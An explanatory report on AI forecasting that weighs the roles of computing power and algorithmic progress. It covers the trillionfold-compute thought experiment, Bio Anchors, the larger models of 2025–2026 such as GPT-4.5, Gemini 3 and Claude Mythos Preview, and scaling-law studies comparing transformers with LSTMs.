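A reviewer of the thought experiment liked the question but not the answers, because the descriptions of the five projects list the inputs and leave the reader to imagine the results. For Amp(GPT-7), for example, the reviewer estimated that a budget the size of GPT-3's would have covered a small version of the same search, with about 1,600 bureaucracies, 1,600 generations and 10,000 calls per run, and asked why no one had tried it. The proposal doesn't explain why 50,000 generations would be enough if 1,600 are too few.

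The forecaster agreed that he could have argued more for the outcomes, for example from scaling laws and from AlphaStar's success at StarCraft. He replied that his main aim was to get people to argue about the right thing. That is a fair defence of the question, but his 90% estimate still rests mostly on intuition.

These calculations are also optimistic. The search in Amp(GPT-7) makes 2.5 × 10¹⁷ function calls. At 2N FLOPs per token, these require 5 × 10³⁴ FLOPs if each call handles a single token, but checking a fact or writing a paragraph takes far more than one token. With 1,000 tokens per call, the search would need 500 times the entire budget, so it would have to be much smaller.

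Another objection is that the designs leave too many details unspecified. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. One critic calculated that a search like Neuromorph's over simulated worms, with 100 generations of 100 worms each living for a day, would cost about three dollars, and asked why convincing simulated worms didn't already exist. The forecaster answered that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron, because their genes can specify what each neuron does, while a human genome is too small to do this for billions of neurons. He also suspected that worm researchers wanted an accurate copy, whereas Neuromorph only has to produce something that works. The critic thought that such projects usually fail on details nobody notices until they try, and that argument alone couldn't rule this out.

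After these discussions, the forecaster lowered his estimate to 80% and listed what could go wrong:

- Scaling laws might break, as they may have done for LSTMs. This would hurt the two projects that enlarge existing networks, but not obviously the other three.
- Long tasks might need long training. If a model can learn to run a year-long project only by attempting year-long projects, each lesson becomes extremely expensive. He gave this about 10%.
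- Something unforeseen might be missing, such as a mental structure so rare that even a huge search would not find it. He gave this about 5%.

He also considered his own possible biases and the more cautious views of other experts, but gave them little weight. He thought a shortage of data would delay progress by a couple of years without changing the answer. He seems to have dismissed this problem too quickly. Amp(GPT-7) needs 10¹⁷ pieces of data, 5,000 times as many as the 20 trillion tokens in the training example near the start of this report, and the thought experiment provides no extra text. OmegaStar and Crystal Nights depend less on existing data because simulated worlds and games can produce their own.

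### From twelve orders of magnitude to three

The answer matters for forecasts that build on a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, usually known as Bio Anchors. Cotra's median estimate was that training transformative AI with the knowledge of the time would take about 10³⁵ FLOPs. She then projected how soon higher spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms would make that possible. Her median implies a 50% chance that 10³⁵ FLOPs would be enough, so someone who gives the thought experiment 80% disagrees with it. The forecaster calculates that this difference alone moves the expected date from just after 2050 to about 2040.

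The growth rate matters at least as much. Astral Codex Ten reports that the forecast put growth in effective compute at about 3.6-fold a year, while later data put it at 10.7-fold. At a constant 3.6-fold, effective compute would take about 22 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude, compared with about 12 years at 10.7-fold. Although the forecast was about hardware needs, most of its error came from underestimating algorithmic progress, which was about 200% a year instead of the assumed 30%.

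*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating the computation needed is the hard part of the forecast, and that averaging several guesses doesn't help if nobody knows how to make a good one. One of Cotra's guesses counted all the computation done by animal brains during evolution, over 90% of it by nematode worms. According to the critique, the thought experiment's author later kept the structure of Cotra's model but replaced her guesses with his own estimate.

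The critique also points out that models began to improve by reasoning for longer before they answer. GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, while each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A forecast based only on training runs would leave out the computation used for this longer reasoning.

A developer today cares less about a trillionfold increase than about the next factor of ten or a thousand. The largest training runs of 2026, at roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs, have covered about four of the twelve orders of magnitude in that trillionfold increase. If all twelve would probably be enough, is that evidence that the next three would be?

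Anyone who becomes convinced that the answer lies below +12 has to move the probability they had above it. The forecaster would spread it over the remaining possibilities in proportion to their current probabilities. A critic replied with a game in which you flip two coins. If the first lands heads, you score 1. If it lands tails, you score 2 if the second lands heads and 3 if it lands tails. The chances of scoring 1, 2 and 3 are 50%, 25% and 25%. Suppose you learn that the second coin landed heads, which rules out a 3. Spreading its 25% in proportion would raise the chance of a 1 to 67%, but the correct answer is still 50%, because the two coins are independent.

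Success with three more orders of magnitude may similarly depend on some discovery that has nothing to do with simulated evolution or giant transformers. The forecaster answered that nobody should be confident that the threshold lies between +7 and +12 orders of magnitude. He thought that someone who gives +12 an 80% chance of being enough should give +9 at least 50% and +6 at least 25%. That is a reasonable warning against overconfidence, but it isn't evidence about what a smaller increase would do.

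### What each tenfold increase might buy

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* considers what happens after AI systems match top human experts. The AI safety organisation guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute could then provide three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and an improvement in quality of about 1.2 standard deviations, all at once. A standard deviation (SD) measures how much people in a profession differ. In a profession of two million, someone 1 SD above the median ranks about 300,000th, 2 SDs about 50,000th, 3 SDs about 2,700th and 4 SDs about 63rd.

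The estimate of 1.2 comes from several comparisons that disagree considerably.

| Comparison | Difference in computation | Difference in ability | SDs per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams for people | 10 to 30 times | 0.5 SD on the SAT, 1.2 on the LSAT, 1.9 on AP calculus | about 1 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 in coding and mathematics contests | about 10 times per step | about 1 SD per step | about 1 |
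| AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, at two points in its training | a little under 3 times | about 1.9 SDs | 2 to 4 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 12% more brain volume | 0.3 SD of IQ | 2 to 6 |

The language models are the most relevant comparison, but newer ones also had better methods and data, so their gains are not due to hardware alone. AlphaGo Zero comes closer to isolating the effect of hardware, because the same program trained for longer. However, comparing two points in one run can exaggerate the gain, and the program searches through possible moves when it plays, a step for which language models may have no equivalent. Brain size may correlate with IQ partly because good health and good genes increase both. Redwood Research gives the most weight to the language models and calls the error bars huge.

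If a tenfold increase in hardware improves performance by about 1.2 standard deviations (SDs), a thousandfold increase would take a model from the median of a two-million-person profession to around its 300th-best member. It would also run 27 times as many copies at about twice the speed. A millionfold increase would take a system that already matched the best experts to about 6 SDs beyond them.

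No human example exists at that level, even among the best people from many copies of the Earth, if human ability reaches its limits at 7 to 9 SDs above the median, as it probably does. This system would be at about 11. Today's best Go programs would probably beat the best player from a billion Earths, which suggests that machines can pass such limits. In other fields, though, being smarter might soon stop helping. A model's strengths also differ so much from a person's that it could far exceed experts at one part of a job before it could do the rest.

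The figures also don't distinguish between gains from hardware and gains from methods. If a developer uses ten times the computation to enlarge both the model and its training data, the model becomes about 3.2 times as large. Each copy then needs about 3.2 times as much computation to run, so ten times the chips can run about 3.2 times as many copies, close to Redwood's figure. But more chips of the same kind would not necessarily make each copy faster, because speed for a single user depends heavily on memory bandwidth. The gain in speed would require better chips or a more efficient design.

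In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Redwood expected large returns from a smaller but still substantial increase in training computation during 2026.

### Chips without ideas, ideas without chips

The trillionfold experiment adds hardware and holds ideas fixed, but we could also imagine the reverse. Suppose we could send 2008 either a shipment of H100s with everything needed to run them but no research papers, or the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer and the best later papers but no chips. Which would bring language models sooner?

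People who prefer the papers argue that researchers in 2008 would not have known what to do with the chips. Adding processors to the neural networks of the time would not have worked, because researchers still had to discover how to scale a network. Faster experiments would have helped, but most of a researcher's time goes into thinking of experiments, writing the code and making sense of the results. With a recipe for a small GPT model, researchers could have assembled a supercomputer from existing chips, or ordered special ones, and had it working within a year.

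A rough calculation supports this for small models. The fastest supercomputer of 2008, IBM's Roadrunner, did about a quadrillion operations a second, roughly as many as one H100, though at higher precision. Training a model with 6 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or 50 days at that speed. GPT-3 would have taken ten years, and one of the largest runs of 2026 about 32,000 years. Researchers in 2008 who had the papers could therefore have trained a working language model, but not one comparable to modern models.

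The argument for the chips is based on how deep learning took off. In 2012, AlexNet won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, more than 10.8 percentage points below the runner-up. Its main components, including its training method, already existed. Its depth made it work, and graphics processors made that depth practical. Defenders of this view ask for an example of an important AI method that succeeded without a lot of computation. Even so, one of them admitted that he would probably choose the transformer paper over the chips.

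No one can run the 2008 experiment, but Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran a similar one with SAT solvers in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020). A SAT solver looks for a way to make a logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. They ran three old solvers (from 1996 to 2003) and three new ones (from 2016 to 2019) on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

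| Problems solved | Old solvers | New solvers |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 computer | 37 to 73 (average 53) | 77 to 106 (average 94) |
| 2019 computer | 71 to 93 (average 80) | 188 to 195 (average 191) |

On average, the new computer alone added 27 solved problems and the new solvers alone added 41. Together they added 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains. Economists call such inputs complements because each adds more when the other is present. Twenty years of better hardware raised the score of the oldest solver, Grasp, only from 73 problems to 76, but roughly doubled the score with the new solvers.

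The exact split depends on the problems chosen, and Fichte and colleagues warn that it may not hold for other sets. The old solvers also had to run as 32-bit programs, which can't use most of a modern computer's memory. That limit is partly what the comparison should capture, because people write software for the machines they have, and old methods may have no way to use what a new machine offers. If transformers behave like SAT solvers, the gain from a thousand times more hardware would depend on whether today's methods resemble Grasp or its successors.

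More hardware could also help researchers find the missing ideas. Some readers of the trillionfold experiment objected that the computation need not go into larger versions of known networks. With 10³⁵ FLOPs, developers could train a trillion different networks, each with as much computation as GPT-3 used, and keep the designs that learn best, which is called neural architecture search. They could also use meta-learning, in which a system learns the rules by which another network learns. Calculating how a change in the learning rule alters every later step of learning takes so much computation that meta-learning methods often skip or approximate it. With enough hardware, researchers could include it. One reader expected learning rules found this way to overtake hand-designed ones eventually, just as networks that learn what to look for in an image overtook programs with hand-written features.

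## Did larger machines bring new abilities in 2025 and 2026?

Nobody has run the trillionfold experiment, but the larger models that developers trained in 2025 and 2026 are a partial test of whether more hardware gives today's transformers new abilities. If it does, some of those abilities should have appeared. The results are hard to interpret because developers also changed their data and training methods, and mostly kept the size of their models secret.

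### GPT-4.5 and the supposed wall

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model so far. The company did not publish the training cost or the number of parameters, but Andrej Karpathy, one of its founding members, put the pretraining compute at about ten times GPT-4's. OpenAI charged $75 per million tokens read and $150 per million written, 30 and 15 times the prices for GPT-4o, its standard model at the time. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had run out of GPUs and that most paying users would have to wait.

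GPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4o on OpenAI's tests. It answered 71% of graduate-level science questions correctly, up from 54%, and solved 37% of problems from a mathematics contest, up from 9%. But o3-mini, a far cheaper model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, scored 80% and 87% on the same two tests. By April, OpenAI had announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API because the cheaper GPT-4.1 did about as well on many tasks.

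Many people already suspected that larger pretraining had stopped improving models. In December 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever predicted that pretraining as we know it would end, because there is only one internet to learn from. In *The Scaling Wall Was A Mirage*, Tunguz (2025) describes an industry convinced throughout 2025 that pretraining had hit a wall.

GPT-4.5 doesn't really show that larger pretraining had stopped working. The model did improve, but it looked bad because reinforcement learning had improved a cheaper model far more. OpenAI had not given GPT-4.5 the same training in reasoning, so nobody outside the company could see what a model of that size would do with it. Such training would have been expensive because a very large model generates text slowly on H100-era servers. The release showed only that larger pretraining was poor value for money in early 2025.

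### What Google said about Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. In a public post that Kellogg (2025) reproduces, Oriol Vinyals, a research vice-president at Google DeepMind, attributed the model's gains to better pretraining and better post-training, the training that follows pretraining. He wrote that the pretraining team had "delivered a drastic jump", as big as any the company had seen between versions, with "no walls in sight". He also wrote that post-training had lots of room for better algorithms.

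This is first-hand evidence that pretraining still improved models, but Vinyals did not say whether the improvement came from more computation. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* adds only that the model is a mixture of experts and not a modified version of an earlier model. Outsiders made conflicting guesses about its size. Kellogg concluded that Gemini 3 was much larger than Gemini 2.5 because it did very well on a test of factual knowledge, where larger open models tend to score higher. Tunguz wrote, without giving a source, that both versions had a trillion parameters, but still took the result as proof that scaling worked.

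If Tunguz is right about the size, Google could still have used more computation by training on more text, or it could have found better text and a better training method. People on both sides of the argument about the wall often confused better pretraining with larger pretraining.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, its best model until then. The company considered the new model too good at attacking software for a general release and offered it only to organisations that maintain important software. The scores below come from the model's *System Card* (2026), which also lists scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

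| Test | Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Fix real problems in large software projects | 53.4% | 77.8% | 57.7% |
| USAMO 2026 | Write proofs for a school mathematics olympiad | 42.3% | 97.6% | 95.2% |
| GraphWalks | Follow links through up to a million tokens | 38.7% | 80.0% | 21.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Answer expert questions in many fields | 40.0% | 56.8% | 39.8% |
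| OSWorld | Operate a computer by mouse and keyboard | 72.7% | 79.6% | 75.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.3% | 94.5% | 92.8% |

GPT-5.4 already had the olympiad ability, which looks like the most dramatic of Mythos Preview's gains. The gains in programming and long texts were new to the field as well as to Anthropic, and so was the model's skill at writing exploits, programs that use a known weakness to take control of other software. Earlier models could rarely write an exploit that would run any code the attacker chose, but Mythos Preview often could. Some testers also said that, for the first time, they could leave a model alone with a task for many hours.

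A model's apparent ability depends partly on the software around it. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up a demanding piece of code. With the standard supporting software, Opus 4.6 made the code 190 times faster and Mythos Preview made it 399 times faster. With an experimental version, Opus 4.6 made it 427 times faster.

Speed can also affect a model's score. Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line, has time limits, so a model that writes slowly can fail a task it could otherwise finish. Mythos Preview scored 82% under the normal rules and 92.1% when Anthropic raised the limits to four hours and used a corrected version of the tasks. Faster memory could therefore raise a score like this without any change to the model.

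### Eight months of progress in two?

Anthropic tracks its progress with the Anthropic ECI (AECI), its own version of Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. The index uses item response theory, a method for comparing students who took different exams. It estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so a model can get a score even if it took only some of the tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal.

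Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting one straight line to its best models' index scores up to a chosen release and another from that release onwards, then dividing the second slope by the first. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of about 4.3. An outside analyst multiplied 4.3 by the two months between the releases and got 8.6 months of progress.

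That number is probably too high. The analyst also read the scores off Anthropic's graph as about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. At the old rate, that eight-point gain would take about six months. Anthropic later fitted a line to its models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year, and found Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it. This puts the model about five months ahead of the trend, or about seven months of progress in two months.

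Even the seven-month figure depends on release dates, which are a poor guide to when models were developed. Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, less than three weeks after the release of Opus 4.6, so work on the two models must have overlapped. The ratio of 4.3 is also based on a single new model. If Anthropic had announced that model a month later with the same scores, the ratio would have been about 2.9.

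### A larger model

The simplest explanation for the jump is that Mythos Preview is a much larger network. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it is about five times larger. Leaked material also described a new tier of Anthropic models above Opus. The timing fits, because racks such as the GB200 had made much larger models practical to serve, though Anthropic has not said what hardware Mythos Preview needed.

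A fivefold increase in training compute could be enough to explain Anthropic's five-month lead. The relation between training compute and task length described earlier suggests that such an increase lengthens the tasks a model can do by a factor of 2.3 to 3.1. Task length has doubled every three to seven months in recent years, so this gain is equivalent to about 4 to 11 months of progress. However, some of the gains attributed to hardware in this relation came from better methods.

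The only figure in circulation for the computation itself, about 10²⁷ FLOPs, began as one researcher's guess, and Anthropic has published nothing to check it against. It is also roughly what Epoch AI's long-term trend for the largest training runs would predict for that date. Computation in line with the trend cannot explain why the model was so unusual, unless Anthropic's earlier models had used less than the trend and this one caught up. Todd considers a version of this possible, since Anthropic had been behind on Epoch AI's index before.

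If size caused the gain, it should have come in one step, progress should then have continued at the old rate, and Anthropic's smaller models should have stayed on the old trend line. Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above that line, within the margin of error. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the gain as a one-time event that had raised the whole line without making it steeper. Both observations fit the size explanation well.

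### Better training and data

Anthropic's account is different, or at least vaguer. It attributes the gains it can identify to human research but withholds the details as research-sensitive. However, it was addressing whether AI had sped up its own development, and human research would include finding out how to train a larger network without problems.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) has better evidence that training mattered. It reports that an early version of Mythos Preview is about as good at cybersecurity as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the version that partners received in April is much stronger. The early version was a snapshot from partway through development, so the two versions presumably have the same number of parameters. If so, a large part of the gain in cybersecurity came from work Anthropic did between them, which may have used a lot of computation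 but did not need a larger network.

If a new recipe caused the jump, smaller models should catch up once Anthropic applies it to them. Opus 4.7 did not, perhaps because it was already nearly finished, but Opus 5 did, ending the larger tier's five-month lead. In the September results, Opus 5 scored 160.73 and Mythos 5, the larger tier's model from June, scored 159.46. The margins of error overlap too much to put either clearly ahead.

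There are other possible explanations. Anthropic may have made Opus 5 larger than earlier Opus models. It also trains its models partly on text written by other models, so Opus 5 could have learned from a Mythos model. Larger machines would then have contributed indirectly, through better training data for a smaller model.

A change in the amount of reasoning seems to explain less. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the larger model, Mythos Preview, scored 86.9% using 226,000 tokens per task, while Opus 4.6 scored 83.7% using 1.11 million. If a model five times the size needs five times as much computation per token, the two used about the same amount of computation per task.

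### The choice of tests

Anthropic says that its index has few tests hard enough for Mythos Preview, and that a different reasonable selection of tests could make the jump look larger or smaller. Because most of the tests are internal, outsiders can't repeat the calculation. One attempt to convert the result to Epoch AI's public scale found a smaller jump, but it seems to have used the wrong score for at least one older model.

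The jump also appears in a separate index that Epoch AI built from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, some of them run by outside groups such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. This makes the jump hard to dismiss as an artefact of Anthropic's selection. However, the benchmarks mostly measure exploit writing, so they provide little evidence about mathematics or office work.

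It is less clear that finding weaknesses is a new ability. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities reported was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same faults if somebody had paid for as long a search. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability. The increase may therefore show what models that already existed can do with a lot of inference compute, which is still an effect of hardware, though not the one people usually have in mind.

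Anthropic also checked whether the model had memorised answers. It removed suspicious problems from three of its programming tests, and the model's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points at its main setting. The olympiad took place after the training data ended, so the model can't have seen those solutions.

The choice of tests thus affects the size of the jump but probably didn't create it. A larger network best explains why the jump came all at once and did not appear in Opus 4.7. Much of what the network could do seems to have come from its training, at least in cybersecurity. These explanations are compatible, and they may depend on each other, since GPT-4.5, a large network without the newest training, was a disappointment.

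### The models of late 2026

After Mythos Preview, Anthropic made this tier better, faster and cheaper. The September model matched or beat its predecessor on tests of programming agents at about half the cost per task. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, announced a further upgrade that writes up to 30% faster and costs less. Fable and Mythos are the same network with different safeguards. The company reports that the new version was useful for designing electronic devices, solved two open problems about black holes and produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

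Anthropic has not disclosed the size of these models or how much computation went into them. A larger network on the same chips would normally generate text more slowly, so growth is an unlikely reason for the November gains unless Anthropic also moved to faster hardware. Better training is the more natural guess, and the September model's abilities also suggest it. METR tested that model before release and found it especially strong on tasks with a clear score and plenty of feedback, where reinforcement learning works best. It was still below expert level on open-ended research. METR thought that Anthropic might have trained it specifically for tasks like one of those in the test.

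How long a model thinks can also change how it ranks. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 at diagnosing real faults in Anthropic's systems. Anthropic says this may be because Mythos 5.1 stopped investigating sooner with the same token budget. Staff still found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for such work.

### How close is this to an experiment?

No developer has published a comparison that isolates the effect of hardware at the scale of these models. To do so, a developer would have to train two models on the same recipe, one with much more computation, and publish the results of both. It would also have to report how much text each model was trained on and let both reason for as long as it improved their answers.

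The best comparison available to the public is between two tiers from the same company in the same season. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judged that Fable 5.2 was not appreciably better than the smaller tier's Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but was worth using for difficult, complex or very long tasks. This is one experienced user's opinion, and the two models may differ in training as well as size. Still, it suggests looking for the benefits of a larger model in those harder or longer tasks, since tests that both tiers nearly pass will not show them, and neither will most everyday use.

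The record of these two years is good evidence against the claim that larger transformers had stopped improving, but only moderate evidence that hardware caused the improvement. The main case depends on a model size inferred from a price, a guessed amount of computation, and a research advance that Anthropic won't describe. The record provides no evidence about new architectures, because nobody outside the companies that built these models knows how much their designs changed.

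## How much of past progress came from architectures and how much from computing power?

Developers keep the size and training of their latest models secret, so researchers who want to separate the effects of architecture and computing power have to study older models or train small ones themselves. According to one widely quoted estimate, better methods made language models 22,000 times more efficient in about a decade. According to another, computing power explains 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models. Both could be roughly right because they measure different things, but neither measures the effect of architecture alone.

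### An estimate from 231 models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text. For 231 models, they knew the size, the amount of training text, the date and the prediction error. They then took the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and let each parameter and each token count for more every year:

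effective parameters = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀))

effective tokens = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀))

Y is the model's date, Y₀ is a reference year, and g and h are the yearly rates of improvement. The fit finds the rates that best explain why newer models predict text better than older ones of the same size trained on the same amount of text. The team tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested each on models left out of the fit. The chosen version explained about 91% of the variation in those models.

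In this fit, the computation needed to reach a given error halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending a similar rate from 2014 to 2023 gives the 22,000-fold gain. Physical computation grew about a million-fold over the same years. On a logarithmic scale, methods therefore account for a little over 40% of the combined growth. Later papers often date the 22,000-fold gain from 2012 and put the growth in computation at ten-million-fold.

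The estimated gain of 22,000 is highly uncertain. Over the same period, a halving time of 14.3 months would give a gain of about 230, and one of 4.5 months would give more than 30 million. Ho and colleagues also note that they never observed a gain of even 10,000 between actual models in their data.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, with a confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That equals nearly two years of algorithmic progress at the average rate. But the estimate assumes that switching to a transformer lowers the error by the same percentage at every scale.

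The main statistical objection is that developers don't choose their dataset sizes at random. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that some developers have better methods than others in the same year, and that they decide how much text to use after seeing how good their methods are. If the best developers can stay ahead with modest datasets, large datasets will look less useful than they are, and the fit will attribute too much progress to better methods, which it represents by the passing of time.

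The exponent on data is about 0.37 in experiments that hold methods fixed, but only about 0.04 in the fit to historical models. The estimated rate of progress is divided by this exponent, so Whitfill's first guess is that the rate is about nine times too high. If that correction applied to the whole estimate, it would shrink the gain from 22,000-fold to about 3-fold, because growth compounds.

That is probably too drastic, because even experiments with tiny models find larger gains. Whitfill says the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and that the bias could run the other way if the developers with the best methods also have the most text. In his simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% or 93%, depending on the direction of the bias. Ho later called this potentially a devastating rebuttal in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

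### Retraining the old networks

Experiments avoid the problem because the researcher decides which network gets which method and how much computation. Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and changed one component at a time. The newer method of marking each token's position gave a gain of 1.44 over the original. A newer activation function, the simple non-linear step inside each layer, gave 1.17. Moving and simplifying the step that keeps numbers in a stable range gave up to 1.87, and a better optimiser gave 1.67. The schedule that sets the size of the training steps made less than 5% difference.

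The whole change from an LSTM to a modern transformer improved efficiency by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the individual gains predicts 21.7. Undoing four of the changes together made the transformer only 1.33 times less efficient, whereas multiplication predicts 3.55 times. This is probably because researchers tune the parts of a network to work together, so an old part does more harm in a modern network than it did in its original setting.

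Adding published estimates for mixture of experts, better text and better tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens) brings the total to about 76, almost 300 times less than Ho's figure. The team therefore looked for improvements whose value grows with scale.

In one study, researchers trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. A transformer with older components improved with computation at nearly the same rate as a modern one, so the growing advantage seems to have come from the switch from LSTMs to transformers rather than from later refinements.

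### Why a steeper curve gains from hardware

The paper summarises these runs with two power laws, where C is training computation in FLOPs. Both networks have the same loss floor of 1.9, which no network can go below.

transformer loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The LSTM's smaller coefficient helps it when computation is scarce, but the transformer's larger exponent makes its loss fall faster as computation grows. Ten times the computation cuts the transformer's avoidable loss, the part above the floor, by about 19% and the LSTM's by about 14%. The table shows the avoidable loss at several computing budgets and how much more computation an LSTM would need to match the transformer.

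| Training computation | Transformer | LSTM | Extra computation the LSTM needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOPs | 5.33 | 5.34 | none |
| 10¹⁵ | 3.47 | 3.92 | 6× |
| 10¹⁷ | 2.26 | 2.88 | 37× |
| 10²⁰ | 1.19 | 1.81 | 540× |
| 10²³ | 0.63 | 1.14 | 7,900× |

At 10¹³ FLOPs, the choice of network makes no difference. Above that, the transformer's advantage grows with computation C in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, which is a 2.4-fold increase for every tenfold increase in computation. Someone who tracked only the efficiency of the latest models would therefore see rapid algorithmic progress even if nobody discovered anything new and only computing power increased.

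Even with these exact curves, the gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers depends on which network one starts from. An LSTM trained with 10²³ FLOPs would do as well as a transformer trained with about 1.5 × 10²⁰, so replacing that LSTM would reduce the computation by a factor of about 650. But an LSTM would need 7,900 times as much computation to match a transformer trained with 10²³ FLOPs.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, which they take as the budget of a notable 2023 model. At that budget, the total gain over an LSTM is 3,360-fold, which breaks down as follows.

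| Change | Gain | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between parameters and training text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and smaller improvements | 2.6× | 12% |

The first two changes together make up 88% of the logarithmic gain, and both matter more at larger scales. Only the first is a change of architecture. The second let Chinchilla beat Gopher.

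At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the total gain from better algorithms would be only about 20-fold. Moore's law, the doubling of chip performance every two years, would have improved hardware more, by a factor of 32 in a decade. On this account, small laboratories gained much less from a decade of better algorithms than large ones did.

### Can such small models support the estimate?

Epoch AI objects that the estimate extends the results by five orders of magnitude. The extrapolation is even larger for the LSTM, whose largest run used about 10¹⁷ FLOPs by the 6 × N × D rule. An LSTM would need 3,360 times as much computation as a 2023 transformer to match it, or about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, more than eight orders of magnitude beyond anything the team ran.

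The LSTMs were also smaller than their parameter counts suggest. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 384 numbers per token, the table that converts tokens into numbers takes up about 19.3 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million parameters. Only about 1.2 million belong to the recurrent layer, which carries information from one token to the next. In the largest transformer, more than half of the parameters are outside this table. The comparison may still be fair, since the team found that a second LSTM layer made results worse, but it is little evidence of how a large LSTM would behave.

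Small changes in the exponents have large effects when the curves are extended this far. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, keeping the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOPs fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the paper, which extended its curves to about 10²³ FLOPs, gave a total of more than 20,000. That nearly matched Ho's number, but because the total is so sensitive to the exponents, the agreement was weak evidence for either estimate.

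In speech, the transformer's advantage over LSTMs also appears to grow with computation, but much more slowly than in text. Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, trained transformers and LSTMs to predict the next moments of recorded speech. The exponents were 0.197 for transformers and 0.167 for LSTMs, and the LSTMs were better at small sizes. At these rates, the transformer's advantage would grow about 1.5-fold with each tenfold increase in computation. Over five orders of magnitude it would grow 8-fold, compared with 87-fold for the text models. Speech may differ from text, but this is the closest independent test of the idea.

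The transformer's advantage over the LSTMs of 2012 also doesn't extend to every newer recurrent network. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compares transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that can process many tokens at once during training. The comparison covers 672 training runs with 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOPs, far beyond the scale of Gundlach's experiments. The xLSTM reached a lower loss for the same computation across the whole range. However, some of the researchers work at NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM, and they compared it only with a standard transformer that uses all its parameters for every token.

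Small experiments can also miss gains. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) studied Canon layers, small additions to a network that mix in information from neighbouring tokens. In models with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the benefit was generally smaller than the difference between runs with different random starting values. With at least ten times as many tokens and better text, transformers with Canon layers did better in every matched comparison. The researchers can't tell whether the extra tokens or the better text revealed the gain. Many architecture studies use the smaller setting and would have reported no effect.

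Mixture of experts may be the most important case. Gundlach and colleagues give it a constant gain of 2, based on earlier studies. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one newer study that finds a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOPs and another that finds a gain of 20 at 10²⁰, with the gain still growing. Using 7 instead of 2 would raise the total from 3,360 to about 11,800. But these gains count only arithmetic, not the extra memory a mixture of experts needs.

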